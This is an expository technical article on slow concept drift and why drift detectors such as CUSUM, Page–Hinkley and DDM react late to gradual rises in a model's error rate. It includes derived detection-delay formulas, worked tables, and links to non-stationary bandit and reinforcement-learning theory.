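# Slow drift that stays below the alarm thresholds of drift detectors

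## What is slow drift, and how does a detector decide to raise an alarm?

Concept drift is a change over time in the process that generates data, so that a predictive model fitted to earlier data no longer fits new data. For example, when fraudsters change their methods, a bank's classifier for fraudulent card payments makes more mistakes even though nobody has altered it. Žliobaitė (2010), in *Learning under Concept Drift*, credits the term to Schlimmer and Granger, who in 1986 published an algorithm for learning from noisy data.

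Organisations that run such models often attach a drift detector, a rule that checks a data stream step by step and decides when to raise an alarm. After an alarm, they usually retrain the model on recent data. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023) observe in *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* that most work on detection assumes an abrupt change. Slow drift consists of many steps that are each small compared with the noise. It is harder to detect because the evidence at any one moment can stay too weak for an alarm while the total change grows large.

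### Patterns of change

Formally, a concept is the joint probability distribution of the inputs X and the correct answer y at a given time t, written P_t(X, y). Bayram, Ahmed and Kassler (2022), in *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation*, define drift as a difference between that distribution at time t and the same distribution some interval w later:

P_t(X, y) ≠ P_{t+w}(X, y)

The joint distribution is the product of P(X), how often each input occurs, and P(y | X), how the answer depends on the input. If only P(X) changes, the drift is called virtual. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that learned to find cars in sunny pictures and then has to work in snow, while what counts as a car stays the same. If P(y | X) changes, the drift is called real. The same paper describes a patient who builds up resistance to a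 drug, which changes the relation between dose and effect. *A survey on concept drift adaptation* (Gama, Zliobaite and colleagues) uses "concept drift" primarily for real drift. Random fluctuation is neither kind of drift, because the source of the data hasn't changed.

Researchers also sort drift by its course over time. In abrupt drift, one concept replaces another at a single moment, as when the COVID-19 pandemic changed what people bought (Khan and Sadaoui, 2026, *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*). In recurring drift, an old concept comes back. In gradual drift, cases come from both the old and the new concept for a period, in changing proportions. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) specifies that the two concepts themselves stay fixed throughout that period. In incremental drift, the concept itself moves through a series of intermediate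 states. According to Žliobaitė, neighbouring states differ so little that an observer notices the change only over a longer period.

Papers use the names for types of drift inconsistently. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) gives an example of incremental drift in which customers receive payment cards with a new kind of chip, and new types of fraud spread until everyone has the new card. Most surveys would call this gradual drift, because it is a mixture of two populations in changing proportions. Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026) also warn in *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* that surveys use "incremental" differently.

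The distinction between gradual and incremental drift often makes no difference to a monitor that reads only a model's mistakes. Suppose a model errs on 20 percent of cases under the old concept and 60 percent under the new one. If the share of new cases rises from zero to a quarter, the chance of an error climbs from 0.20 to 0.30. A single concept that changes incrementally can produce the same climb. If successive cases are independent, the two sequences of right and wrong answers have identical statistics, and no rule that reads only those sequences can tell them apart. If old and new cases arrive in long alternating runs, the errors come in bursts and the sequences do differ. "Slow drift" therefore covers both gradual and incremental drift whenever the steps are small relative to the noise. The drift rate, r, is the amount by which the monitored average, usually the error rate, changes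 per step.

### Inputs or errors

A detector can monitor either the model's inputs or its mistakes. The sequence of mistakes is called the error stream, and in the simplest case it is a string of ones for wrong predictions and zeros for right ones. Producing it requires labels, meaning the correct answers, which often come late or never. Pullu and colleagues, who work with data from the Turkish online retailer Trendyol, mention return notifications and moderators' approvals as examples of this sparse feedback.

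Inputs are attractive to monitor because they are available immediately. But Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026) point out in *The Window Dilemma* that a detector that uses only inputs can detect only changes in their distribution, P(X). If fraudsters learn to make their payments look ordinary in every recorded feature, the error rate rises while the inputs hardly change. Inputs can also shift without making the model less accurate, which causes a false alarm. Bayram and colleagues name such false alarms as the weakness of input-based monitoring, and the need for quick feedback as the main weakness of error-based monitoring.

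The best-known detectors for classifiers, including DDM and ADWIN, monitor the error stream. Hinder and colleagues argue against using errors for general monitoring, because a change in the data can leave a model's decision boundary, and therefore its error rate, unchanged. The link between a model's loss and drift is therefore loose and depends on the type of model. This is a serious objection for an engineer who wants to know whether a sensor is wearing out, but much less so when the concern is errors accumulating unnoticed, since a change that causes no errors does no harm of that sort.

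### A coin whose chance of heads creeps up

Suppose a model has a 0.20 chance of error on each prediction, independent of its other errors, and that chance rises by 0.0001 with every prediction. It reaches 0.21 after a hundred predictions, 0.30 after a thousand and 0.40 after two thousand. We can observe only whether each prediction is wrong, not the underlying chance of error. Without drift, a hundred predictions would contain 20 errors on average, and luck typically moves that count by about 4 in either direction. The drift adds only half an error, on average, to the first hundred predictions.

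A detector has to decide from such tosses whether the present differs from a reference by more than luck would explain. The reference is the past data or value used for comparison. In *Learning under Concept Drift*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2020) divide the work into stages: collect some data, optionally condense it, compute a measure of difference, and test whether noise alone could have produced a difference that large. They regard the measure as meaningless without the test, which is fair because two batches of tosses from the same coin almost never agree exactly.

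Cumulative detectors add up small deviations from the reference. With a reference of 0.20, each head adds 0.8 to a running total and each tail subtracts 0.2, so for an unchanged coin these changes cancel on average. Once the chance of heads rises, the total tends upward. The common design also subtracts a small tolerance k at each step, keeps the total from falling below zero, and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold λ. The statistician E. S. Page introduced this design under the name CUSUM. The Page–Hinkley test is a relative of it, and DDM (the Drift Detection Method) also pools evidence over time, comparing the running error rate with its lowest level so far. In *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021) contrast CUSUM with the older Shewhart chart, which tests each observation or batch by itself. Accumulation helps most when the change is small,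 because a single toss reveals almost nothing about the coin's chance of heads.

Window detectors compare two stretches of data, typically a recent one and an earlier one, and raise an alarm if their averages (or whole distributions) differ enough. Some use stretches of fixed length, while ADWIN tries many places to cut the recent stream in two. Two neighbouring stretches of 100 tosses from the creeping coin differ by one head on average, which is small next to the chance variation of about six. Two neighbouring stretches of 1,000 tosses differ by 100 heads, with chance variation of about twenty, so the drift is easy to see. But this comparison needs 2,000 tosses, and by then the error rate has doubled. Gower-Winter and colleagues state the general rule that short windows react quickly, long windows give stability, and slow drift requires long windows.

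Averaging inside the windows also blurs a slow change. Gower-Winter and colleagues illustrate this with a normally distributed quantity whose mean climbs steadily from 0 to 10 while its standard deviation stays at 1. If the record is split in the middle, the halves have means of about 2.5 and 7.5. The gap between them is half the true change, and neither half resembles the start or the end of the record. They draw the strong conclusion that any alarm reflects how someone split the window and need not reflect what happened in the world. Hinder and colleagues agree that a bad split can, in severe cases, make drift vanish from the comparison, but they cite theoretical work suggesting that this is not a problem in practice. For a steady climb, averaging never hides the change completely, but it shrinks the measured difference, which makes a small change harder to detect.

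### False alarms and detection delay

A false alarm is an alarm raised when nothing has changed. The detection delay is the number of steps between the start of a change and the alarm. Every detector has to balance the two, and the user sets that balance through the threshold λ or, in some designs, through a false-alarm level δ, the probability of an alarm under no change that the user will accept. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, calls a rule that reacts too readily "trigger-happy", while a rule that is too cautious about false alarms detects real changes late. In 1954, Page proposed measuring the two risks by the mean time to a false alarm and the mean time to detection.

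Xie and colleagues show the trade-off between detection delay and false alarms on one simulated stream. The values have a standard deviation of 1, and at step 500 their mean moves from 0 to 0.1, a shift too small to see in a plot. CUSUM with a threshold of 2 raises its alarm 60 steps after the change. With a threshold of 1, it would react sooner, but it raises a false alarm at step 112, before the mean has changed. The average delay over many streams can be quite different.

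Xie and colleagues present Lai's result that, for very low false-alarm rates, no rule can have a worst-case average delay much below the logarithm of the inverse false-alarm rate, divided by the information that each observation carries about the change. With normal noise, this information grows with the square of the shift, so a shift half as large takes about four times as long to detect. The theory behind these figures concerns abrupt changes, where the full shift is present from the first step, whereas in slow drift the delay is counted from when the shift is practically zero.

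Hinder and colleagues make the same point about sample size. They argue that because a shift can always be too small for the data at hand, nobody can rule out misses, so a detector should aim to control false alarms. They add that very mild drifts usually do less damage, so missing one may not matter much. That is reasonable for a coin that moves from 0.20 to 0.21 and stays there, but not for one that makes the same small move every hundred tosses, because each move is small enough to ignore but together they double the error rate.

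### Anchored and moving references

How quickly evidence of slow drift builds up depends on which past data a detector compares with the present. An anchored reference stays fixed, such as the first hundred tosses or the error rate that engineers measured before launch. A moving reference takes in recent data and so follows the drift. Pullu and colleagues used both. On public test streams, they slid two adjacent windows along together and compared each present window with the one just before it. On Trendyol's table of 137.5 million rows, into which they injected artificial drift, they compared each successive block with one fixed sample from before the drift.

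If a detector compares the latest hundred tosses of the creeping coin with the hundred just before them, the expected gap is one head. That is true after two thousand tosses and after six thousand, when the chance of heads has reached 0.80. If the detector compares the latest hundred with the first hundred instead, the expected gap grows by one head with every further hundred tosses. After two thousand tosses it is about 19 heads, three times the standard deviation expected from chance alone.

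A reference can also move while its starting point stays fixed. *No Free Lunch But A Cheaper Supper* (2019), on finding anomalies in streams, distinguishes a reference group that stops changing after a start-up period from a landmark window, which keeps its starting point but adds every new observation. Lu and colleagues describe ECDD, a detector that made this switch when it adapted a control chart from industrial quality control. It replaces the constant error rate at the centre of the conventional chart with the error rate estimated over all data so far. For the coin, that running average is 0.30 after two thousand tosses, when the true chance is 0.40. Under a steady climb, such a reference moves half as fast as the drift, so the comparison shows only half of the change.

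Anchoring also has drawbacks. If only 14 of the first hundred tosses happen to be heads, the reference stays at 0.14, and an unchanged coin looks worse than its reference in most later stretches. A longer start-up period reduces this risk if the drift has not already begun. Retraining the model also requires a new anchor, since the old error rate belonged to a different model. Pullu and colleagues note that many comparisons against one reference are not independent, which makes the nominal false-alarm level hard to interpret. A static reference also does not help when the signal is too faint. In the weakest settings Pullu and colleagues tried, where the injected change flipped between 0.29 and 0.57 percent of cases, neither of the two tests they ran across the full table could reliably distinguish drift from no drift.

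## How can errors add up while no single step looks alarming?

Even a detector with an anchored reference misses a slow rise in the error rate for a while, because each new prediction adds little evidence. A short calculation shows how long. Suppose engineers measured a model's exact error rate, μ, before launch. After launch, the true rate rises by r with every prediction, so at step i it is μ + ri. Individual results vary around the true rate with variance s², and the detector compares each one with μ.

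### The evidence from a steady climb

Statisticians weigh an observation by its log-likelihood ratio, the logarithm of how many times more probable the observation is under one hypothesis than under another. The two hypotheses here are a steady climb and no change. Probabilities of independent observations multiply, so their logarithms add, and a running sum measures the evidence so far. With normal noise, the result x_i contributes

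[2ri(x_i − μ) − r²i²] / (2s²)

Cao, Xie and Gebraeel (2015), in *Multi-Sensor Slope Change Detection*, use this formula for equipment such as aircraft engines, whose sensor readings begin to climb or fall steadily when a part wears. In a real climb x_i exceeds μ by ri on average, and the expected contribution comes to r²i²/(2s²). The hundredth prediction therefore adds ten thousand times as much evidence as the first. The squares of the numbers from 1 to t add up to about t³/3, so the expected evidence after t steps is

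r²t³ / (6s²)

The alarm comes when the evidence reaches L, the logarithm of the odds against a false alarm that the user asks for. L is the threshold λ of a cumulative detector, measured in units of evidence. Setting the two equal gives the detection delay:

t = (6s²L / r²)^(1/3)

Meanwhile the model makes ri more errors at step i, on average, than it used to. By the alarm these excess errors have added up to

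rt² / 2

For the coin with a 0.20 chance of heads, s² is 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.16. An L of 6.9 corresponds to odds of 1,000 to 1. The formulas then give the following delays.

| Drift rate per step | Steps to the alarm | Error rate at the alarm | Excess errors by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 870 | 0.287 | 38 |
| 0.00001 | 4,050 | 0.240 | 82 |
| 0.000001 | 18,800 | 0.219 | 176 |

No single prediction stands out in any of these cases. The last prediction before the alarm contributes about 0.024 of the 6.9 units that the detector needs at the fastest rate, and about 0.001 at the slowest. In 18,800 predictions, the unchanged model would have made 3,760 errors, and chance typically shifts that count by about 55. Together, the 176 excess errors are 3.2 times that typical shift, and the ratio is the same in the other rows.

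Drift that is ten times slower takes 4.6 times as long to flag. By then the error rate has risen less than half as far, but 2.2 times as many excess errors have accumulated over the longer delay.

Abrupt changes follow the steeper square law that Lai's result implies. If the error rate jumps by δ and stays there, the alarm comes after 2s²L/δ² steps, so a jump ten times smaller leads to ten times as many excess errors before the alarm. *Online change point detection under heavy-tailedness and contamination* (2026) reports simulations that agree with this for small jumps. Over 1,000 simulated streams at each size, the mean delay first fell as the inverse square of the jump size, then more slowly, and levelled off for large jumps. Slow drift is the milder case because it keeps growing. A jump from 0.20 to 0.21 would take about 22,000 steps to flag, longer than the slowest drift in the table.

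### Does the law hold outside the formula?

Cao and colleagues simulated 100 data streams, 10 of which began to climb at the start, and set the threshold so that a false alarm came once in 5,000 steps on average. The mean delay was 54.15 steps at a slope of 0.01 and 12.74 steps at a slope of 0.09. The ratio is 4.25, close to the 4.33 that the cube-root law predicts. They also prove that no detector can beat this delay by more than a fraction that shrinks to zero as the average time between false alarms grows.

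The law extends to drift of any shape. Liang, Tartakovsky and Veeravalli (2021) show in *Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations* that, for low false-alarm rates, the worst-case average delay is at least the number of steps n at which the expected evidence, g(n), reaches L. A version of CUSUM attains this bound. If the mean climbs steadily, g grows with the cube of n. If the mean grows exponentially, as infections do early in an epidemic wave, the delay grows only with the logarithm of L.

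Liang and colleagues also ran their detector on daily new COVID-19 cases in Wayne County (Michigan), New York City and Hamilton County (Ohio). They estimated the normal level from the 20 days before 15 June 2021 and kept it fixed as an anchored reference. They set the false-alarm rate at 1 in 1,000. The daily counts were noisy, but the accumulated evidence stayed near zero at first and then climbed almost vertically. In all three places it crossed the threshold around late July and stayed above it. Three series from one summer are a small test, and the detection delay can't be measured because nobody knows on which day each wave began. The example does show how accumulating evidence against a fixed level can produce a clear signal from noisy data.

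The formula also rests on assumptions that a real monitor rarely meets in full, such as that the detector's designers know the slope r. Cao and colleagues instead estimate the slope from the data, and the delay law still holds. In their simulations, even a detector built for abrupt shifts reacted almost as fast, though it misjudged when the drift had begun. To see why the difference is small, suppose a detector can compare μ with the average since any starting point. The best starting point leaves out the first third of the climb but keeps eight ninths of the evidence, which lengthens the delay by only 4 percent.

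An inexact reference delays detection and lets more errors build up. If μ is the average of only 100 predictions made before the drift, part of the climb looks like an error in that average. For the coin at r = 0.0001, the delay rises from 870 to about 1,300 steps and the excess errors from 38 to about 84, even if the detector is given the drift's starting point. *A Note on Online Change Point Detection* (Yu, Madrid Padilla and colleagues, 2020) treats the related case of a jump from an unknown mean. Its guarantee requires that the number of observations before the jump, multiplied by the squared jump and divided by the noise variance, exceed a certain multiple of a logarithm. A smaller change therefore needs a longer record from before it. Yu and colleagues show that no method can do without this condition when several changes follow one another.

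The threshold in the worked example is also too low for the slowest drift. A detector usually has to consider every possible starting moment, and Liang and colleagues then guarantee an average of at least e^L steps to a false alarm, which is only 1,000 steps when L is 6.9. A detector that takes 18,800 steps to raise a real alarm should have a much longer guarantee. Raising it to a million steps doubles L to 13.8. Because the delay grows with the cube root of L, it increases by only 26 percent, to about 23,700 steps, and the excess errors rise from 176 to 280.

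The 870-step delay assumes normally distributed noise. Because the data are ones and zeros, a more exact calculation lengthens it by about 2 percent. Errors that come in bursts matter more: if they quadruple the variance of long averages, the delay grows by 59 percent. All these figures are averages, and in a single run the coin's alarm could easily come 150 steps earlier or later.

### Four ways to lose the evidence

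A detector with an anchored reference therefore catches slow drift eventually, though late, even if the error rate stops climbing. Suppose the error rate settles at 0.21. Each further prediction still adds about 0.0003 units of evidence on average, and the alarm comes after some 22,000 predictions. More generally, according to Liang and colleagues, detection becomes extremely poor unless accumulated evidence grows faster than the logarithm of the number of steps.

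Slow drift stays undetected indefinitely only when something stops the evidence from accumulating. A moving reference, a bounded window, a tolerance or absorption can each do this. "Undetected" here means that alarms are hardly more frequent than they would be without drift, since any detector that runs long enough will eventually raise an alarm by chance.

If the reference moves along with the data, the gap between past and present stays the same size, as with the coin's neighbouring stretches of tosses. For two neighbouring stretches of w results each, the expected evidence stays at r²w³/(4s²), which is 0.016 units for the coin at r = 0.0001 and w = 100. The extreme case is to subtract each reading from the next one. This turns a slope into a constant shift, which a standard detector can handle, but Cao and colleagues reject it because it doubles the noise variance. In their engine data,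 one sensor's readings rose visibly, but the rise almost disappeared after the subtraction.

A bounded window limits how many steps can contribute evidence. If the reference is anchored and the detector pools only the last w results, a lasting change of size d can supply at most wd²/(2s²) units of evidence. For the coin and a window of 100, the expected evidence reaches 6.9 only if the error rate has risen by about 0.15. A steady climb at r = 0.000001 takes about 149,000 steps to get there, compared with 18,800 without the window. If the climb stops at 0.21, the expected evidence never reaches 6.9, and the chance of an alarm in each window rises only from about 1 in 10,000 to about 3 in 10,000. Cao and colleagues knowingly accept this limit in order to store less data, and the window length sets the smallest change they aim to detect. The Shewhart chart is the extreme case because it ignores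 past data, and Xie and colleagues attribute its weakness to the information this loses.

The harm from a short window depends on the shape of the drift. In a steady climb, the second half of the period supplies seven eighths of the evidence, so a window somewhat shorter than the delay loses little of it. Liang and colleagues found the same when they simulated an exponentially growing mean. A window of 12 steps did nearly as well as one of 100, although the delays were longer than 12 steps. In simulations of a change that faded with time, windows shorter than the delay did clearly worse because the strongest evidence came at the start.

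Cumulative detectors subtract a tolerance, k, from every deviation. A CUSUM tuned to detect a jump of size δ sets k to δ/2, so that its running total trends downward when nothing has changed and upward after a jump of that size. A change that stays below δ/2 leaves the total trending downward. If the reference is anchored and the error rate climbs steadily by r per step, the deviation takes k/r steps to pass the tolerance. For k = 0.01 and r = 0.000001, that is 10,000 steps and 50 excess errors before the total begins to trend upward. If the climb stops before it reaches the tolerance, the total never trends upward.

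Combining a tolerance with a moving reference makes slow drift harder to detect than using either alone. If the reference trails 1,000 steps behind the present and the error rate rises by r = 0.000001 per step, the gap between them settles at 0.001. A tolerance of 0.005, subtracted at every step, is five times that gap, so the running total keeps returning to zero no matter how far the error rate rises.

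Absorption removes the gap itself, because someone has updated the model, its noise estimate or its calibration on drifted data. The drift may remain, but the monitored number no longer contains enough evidence of it. The mathematics of a fading gap shows how quickly that evidence can run out. Liang and colleagues study a shift that shrinks with the number of steps n as n^(−θ), so its evidence grows as n^(1−2θ). At θ = 0.2, doubling L multiplies the delay by 3.2, compared with 1.26 for a steady climb. At θ = 0.5 the evidence grows only with the logarithm of n, and at larger values of θ it never exceeds a fixed limit.

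### An agent that plans for the worst case

Sparse observation lengthens the delay in a way that the error-rate examples don't show. Suppose an agent distrusts its model of the world. It keeps a fixed set of possible models, calculates what each plan would earn under the model in the set least favourable to it, and chooses the plan with the highest result. That result is a guaranteed minimum if the real world lies within the set.

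Suppose one action in one state succeeds with probability 0.5, and the set allows 0.1 on either side. The true probability falls by 0.00001 per step, so it reaches 0.4 at step 10,000 and lies outside the set from then on. But the agent visits this state only once every 100 steps, so it has seen only 100 outcomes by then. The probability moves by 0.001 between visits, and s² is 0.25, which gives about 0.67 units of evidence out of the 6.9 needed for an alarm. The alarm comes after about 218 visits, near step 21,800, when the probability has fallen to 0.28 and the guarantee has been void for 11,800 steps.

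This calculation assumes the monitor compares outcomes with the centre of the set. A designer might prefer an alarm only when the truth has left the set, because drift inside it breaks no guarantee. The monitor would then compare outcomes with the set's edge, in effect allowing a tolerance of 0.1, and evidence would start to build only at step 10,000. The alarm would need roughly another 215 visits and would come near step 31,500.

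How wrong can the guarantee be in the meantime? Let d be the total-variation distance between the true transition probabilities and the centre of the set. Total-variation distance is the largest difference in probability that two distributions assign to any event, so for an action that either succeeds or fails it is just the difference in the chance of success. Let ρ be the radius of the set, R the largest reward per step, and γ the discount factor, by which the agent multiplies the value of rewards for each step of waiting. The guaranteed value can then exceed the true value of the agent's plan by at most

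γ(d − ρ)R / (1 − γ)²

Some model in the set lies within d − ρ of the truth, and the worst-case figure is at most the plan's value under that model. All future rewards together are worth at most R/(1 − γ), so a difference of d − ρ in where the next step leads can change the value of the future by at most (d − ρ)R/(1 − γ). The same error can recur at every step, and summing the discounted errors multiplies this bound by another 1/(1 − γ).

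With γ = 0.9 and R = 1, the maximum value is 10. If the truth lies 0.01 outside the set, the guarantee can be wrong by up to 0.9. When the alarm sounds in the example, the truth lies 0.118 outside the set and the bound on this error is 10.6. Because that exceeds the maximum value, the bound guarantees nothing.

The bound describes the worst case, in which the agent meets the misjudged transition at every step. In the example, the agent meets it once in a hundred steps. A discrepancy of 0.01 there causes a loss of at most about 0.1 for a plan that starts in the affected state, and about 0.009 on average over the agent's steps. The loss from any one rare state is therefore small, but the losses could add up if many rare states drift together, because each would go unflagged for as long as the one in the example.

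Work on agents that act over a fixed number of steps has a counterpart to the squared factor. *SkillShift-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for web agents in changing environments, measures changes in rewards and transitions separately, then multiplies the transition change by the number of steps H in an episode before adding the two. A wrong reward misleads the agent once per step, but a wrong transition also distorts the value of all later steps.

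### Learning under a budget of total change

These two sums of changes are variation budgets, and the theory built on them handles slow drift without a detector. The learner is designed on the assumption that the total change over its lifetime will not exceed a certain limit, and it forgets old data at a rate suited to that limit.

Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, worked this out for the multi-armed bandit, a problem in which a learner repeatedly chooses one of K options and sees only the reward of the option it chose. The variation budget V_T caps the sum, over T rounds, of the largest change in any option's average reward from one round to the next. Regret is the reward that the learner misses compared with an oracle that always picks the currently best option. Besbes and colleagues prove that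 the best achievable worst-case regret is, up to a factor logarithmic in K, of order

(K·V_T)^(1/3) · T^(2/3)

Their proof of the lower bound on regret uses drift hidden in noise. They divide the rounds into batches and in each batch make one randomly chosen option better than the rest, by a margin so small that no learner can reliably find it before the batch ends. The learner loses a little in every round, and when the next batch begins, what it has learned no longer helps. The hardest environments thus spread their budget over many small changes. If the best option changes only a fixed number of times, a learner can keep regret to order √T. With a fixed budget but no limit on the number of changes, regret rises to order T^(2/3).

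Besbes and colleagues reach the limit with Rexp3, a method that restarts a standard bandit algorithm from scratch at fixed intervals. A longer interval leaves more data for estimating each option, but more of that data is out of date. They call this a tension between remembering and forgetting.

For a steady drift, the budget is V_T = rT, and the restart interval is proportional to r^(−2/3), the same power of r as in the detection delay. With two options, the restart interval is about 520 steps at r = 0.0001 and about 11,100 at r = 0.000001, compared with detection delays of 870 and 18,800 steps. The powers match because an average over n observations has noise of about s/√n, while the drift over those n steps is rn. The two are equal when n is (s/r)^(2/3). Before that point, a detector can't distinguish the drift from noise, and a learner gains little by discarding data.

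The losses also match, since regret per step and the average number of excess errors per step up to the alarm, rt/2, are both proportional to r^(1/3). For the coin, that average is 0.044 at r = 0.0001 and 0.0094 at r = 0.000001, so a drift a hundred times slower reduces the loss per step by a factor of only 4.6. Besbes and colleagues point out that when the budget grows in proportion to T, so does the regret, which means the average loss does not fall to zero over time.

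Their simulations roughly support the theory, though regret grew faster than predicted at every budget growth rate they tried. They ran Rexp3 on two options whose average rewards rose and fell as sine waves, with a budget of 3 and T between 3,000 and 40,000 rounds, repeating each setting 20,000 times. Regret grew as T to the power 0.70, close to the predicted 0.67. When they let the budget grow with the square root of T, the fitted power was 0.92, compared with a predicted 0.83.

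A learner can also discard old data without fixed restarts. *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits* (Wei and Srivastava, 2021) shows that periodic resetting, a sliding window and gradual discounting of old observations all achieve the best possible order of regret. A bounded window therefore works well for a learner even though it keeps a detector from noticing slow drift. The learner needs a current estimate, which old data distorts, while the detector needs old data to show that the present differs from the past.

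The results carry over to reinforcement learning, where actions also change the state of the world. The budget there covers changes in both rewards and transition probabilities. *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines it as the sum of the largest changes from each episode to the next. *Model-Free Non-Stationary RL* (2020) restarts its learner at intervals that grow as (T/Δ)^(2/3), where Δ is the total change, which is the same exponent as for bandits. *Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2020) combines restarts with a model that can handle many states, and proves the first lower bound on regret for drifting decision processes.

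A budget of total change suits slow drift better than a count of changes does. *Hedging the Drift* (2019) notes that a count treats a tiny change as a full switch. Under steady drift, the count would equal the number of steps, making a guarantee based on it useless. A budget also treats slow and abrupt change the same way, an advantage that *Efficient Learning in Non-Stationary Linear Markov Decision Processes* (2020) stresses.

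The main difficulty is that the right pace of forgetting depends on the budget, which nobody knows in advance. Several of these works therefore add a way to handle an unknown budget, though the one from Zhou and colleagues gives a slightly worse guarantee. Zhang (2026), in *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits*, shows that some loss from not knowing the budget is unavoidable even when rewards contain no noise. An option may improve while the learner is not trying it, so the learner has to keep checking options that look inferior, and how often it should check depends on the budget. Zhang proves that no single policy can match the best rates for all budgets at once, and that the shortfall grows at least as fast as the fourth root of the number of rounds per option.

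A restart schedule also raises no alarm, so the people who run the system can't tell from it whether the world has changed. It limits what a learner loses to drift, but only if the model keeps learning, so it doesn't help an organisation whose model stays frozen after launch.

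## Why are DDM and Page–Hinkley slow to react to a slow rise in error?

DDM and the Page–Hinkley test are slow to raise an alarm when the error rate climbs gradually. DDM averages each new error with all the errors since its last reset. The Page–Hinkley test usually measures errors against a similar average, and it also subtracts a tolerance. Pesaranghader, Viktor and Paquet (2017), in *Reservoir of Diverse Adaptive Learners and Stacking Fast Hoeffding Drift Detection Methods*, note that DDM needs little memory because it keeps only a few variables. With so few variables, a detector can't separate recent results from old ones.

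### DDM's rule

*Learning with Drift Detection* (Gama, Medas and colleagues, 2004) introduced DDM. The method is based on the premise that a learning model's error rate falls as it sees more examples, provided the source of the data doesn't change. A significant rise in the error rate therefore suggests drift.

After the i-th prediction, DDM calculates the running error rate p_i, which is the share of wrong predictions since the last reset. It also calculates the standard deviation of that share:

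s_i = √(p_i(1 − p_i) / i)

Whenever p_i + s_i falls below its previous lowest value, DDM stores the current pair as p_min and s_min. It then applies two tests:

- warning if p_i + s_i ≥ p_min + 2·s_min
- alarm if p_i + s_i ≥ p_min + 3·s_min

After an alarm, Gama and colleagues train a new model on the examples that arrived between the warning and the alarm, and reset the statistics. If the error rate reaches the warning level and then falls back, they treat the warning as false. DDM also waits for 30 examples before it tests anything, because a single example has too much weight before then, according to scikit-multiflow's *skmultiflow.drift_detection.DDM*. CapyMOA, a current Python library for data streams, still defaults to 30 examples and to warning and alarm levels of 2 and 3.

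DDM's warning and alarm levels are looser than the 95 and 99 percent confidence Gama and colleagues describe, because the standard deviation s_i also appears on the left side of the rule. In a long stable stretch, s_i is almost equal to s_min, so the running error rate needs to rise by only about one s_min for a warning and two for an alarm.

### How old data dilute a rise

Suppose the coin from the earlier examples, with its 0.20 chance of error, stays stable for 100,000 predictions before it begins to drift. It has then produced about 20,000 errors, a count that typically varies by 126 through chance. DDM raises its alarm when the count is about two such deviations, or 253 errors, above the number expected at the old rate. The drift has to add these 253 errors to a count that already includes the chance variation of 100,000 old results, which contain no information about the drift.

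The delay follows from the rule. Let N be the number of stable predictions and σ the standard deviation of a single result, which is 0.4 for this coin. After m steps of drift, the model has made rm²/2 excess errors on average. If m is much smaller than N, these raise the running error rate by about rm²/(2N). The alarm needs a rise of 2σ/√N. Setting the two equal gives

m = 2·√(σ/r)·N^(1/4)

For r = 0.0001, the formula gives these delays:

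| Stable predictions before the drift | Steps to the alarm | Error rate at the alarm | Excess errors by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,260 | 0.33 | 80 |
| 100,000 | 2,250 | 0.42 | 253 |
| 1,000,000 | 4,000 | 0.60 | 800 |

A detector that adds up evidence against a known, fixed error rate needs 870 steps to detect the drift, and 38 excess errors occur in that time, however long the stable period was. DDM's delay grows by a factor of 1.8 with every tenfold increase in N. DDM detects the drift after 2σ√N excess errors, regardless of the drift rate, so a slower drift takes longer to detect.

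The formula leaves the drifting steps out of the total number of predictions, so its estimate is slightly too low. The gap is about 8 percent in the first row of the table and under 2 percent in the others, but it widens for slower drift. At r = 0.000001 and N = 100,000, the formula gives 22,500 steps and the fuller calculation gives about 26,000.

Anderson, Koh and colleagues (2019) note in *Recurring Concept Meta-learning for Evolving Data Streams* that DDM can become insensitive over long periods because it relies on the average error rate since the last drift.

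The dilution also affects the model that replaces the old one. DDM's warning comes after about 71 percent of the delay, so with N = 100,000 the warning comes at step 1,590 and the alarm at step 2,250. The new model learns from only the 660 or so examples that arrive between them, while the old model's error rate rises from 0.36 to 0.42. The concept is still changing when the new model takes over, but the reset clears the old data from DDM's average.

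### When the recorded minimum is wrong

These delays assume that every count equals its average, and that DDM stored its minimum at the last stable step, when the running error rate was exactly 0.20. In a real run, random variation can make DDM store its minimum much earlier.

If the coin produces 175 errors in its first 1,000 predictions instead of the expected 200, which is two standard deviations below average, DDM stores p_min = 0.175 and s_min = 0.012. The running rate later returns to 0.20, so p_i + s_i never falls below the recorded 0.187. The alarm level stays at 0.211, whereas the ideal level after 100,000 steps would be 0.204. Under the same drift of 0.0001 per step, the alarm takes about 4,500 steps instead of 2,250, and about 1,000 excess errors accumulate.

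The running rate moves a lot early on, so it can also rise two deviations above its recorded minimum by chance and trigger a false alarm. Such alarms become rarer as the history grows, because a long average hardly moves. A false alarm has a useful side effect, because the reset makes N small again.

A slow rise that starts early causes a different problem, because the recorded minimum then follows the drift. If the error rate climbs from the first prediction, the running rate is on average μ + ri/2, where μ is the error rate at the start. DDM tracks this plus the standard deviation:

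p_i + s_i ≈ μ + ri/2 + σ/√i

At first the last term shrinks faster than the middle term grows, so the sum keeps falling and DDM keeps storing new minimums that already include some drift. The sum stops falling at step i = (σ/r)^(2/3), which is 252 at r = 0.0001 and 5,430 at r = 0.000001.

From then on the record stays fixed, and the alarm comes at about 6.2·(σ/r)^(2/3) steps. For the coin, that is 1,560 steps at r = 0.0001 and 33,600 at r = 0.000001. The delay grows with the same power of σ/r as that of a detector that knows the original error rate, but it is 1.8 times as long.

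The original experiments could not have shown the dilution after long stable periods, because Gama and colleagues used eight artificial datasets with only 1,000 examples per concept. The one dataset they label gradual has four concepts, each a larger circle further to the right than the last. On this dataset, detection reduced the final error of a decision tree from 0.205 to 0.109, but that of a neural network only from 0.233 to 0.225. A perceptron, a simple linear classifier, got slightly worse. The gains were far larger on some of the abrupt datasets. On one of these, the neural network's error fell from 0.351 to 0.002.

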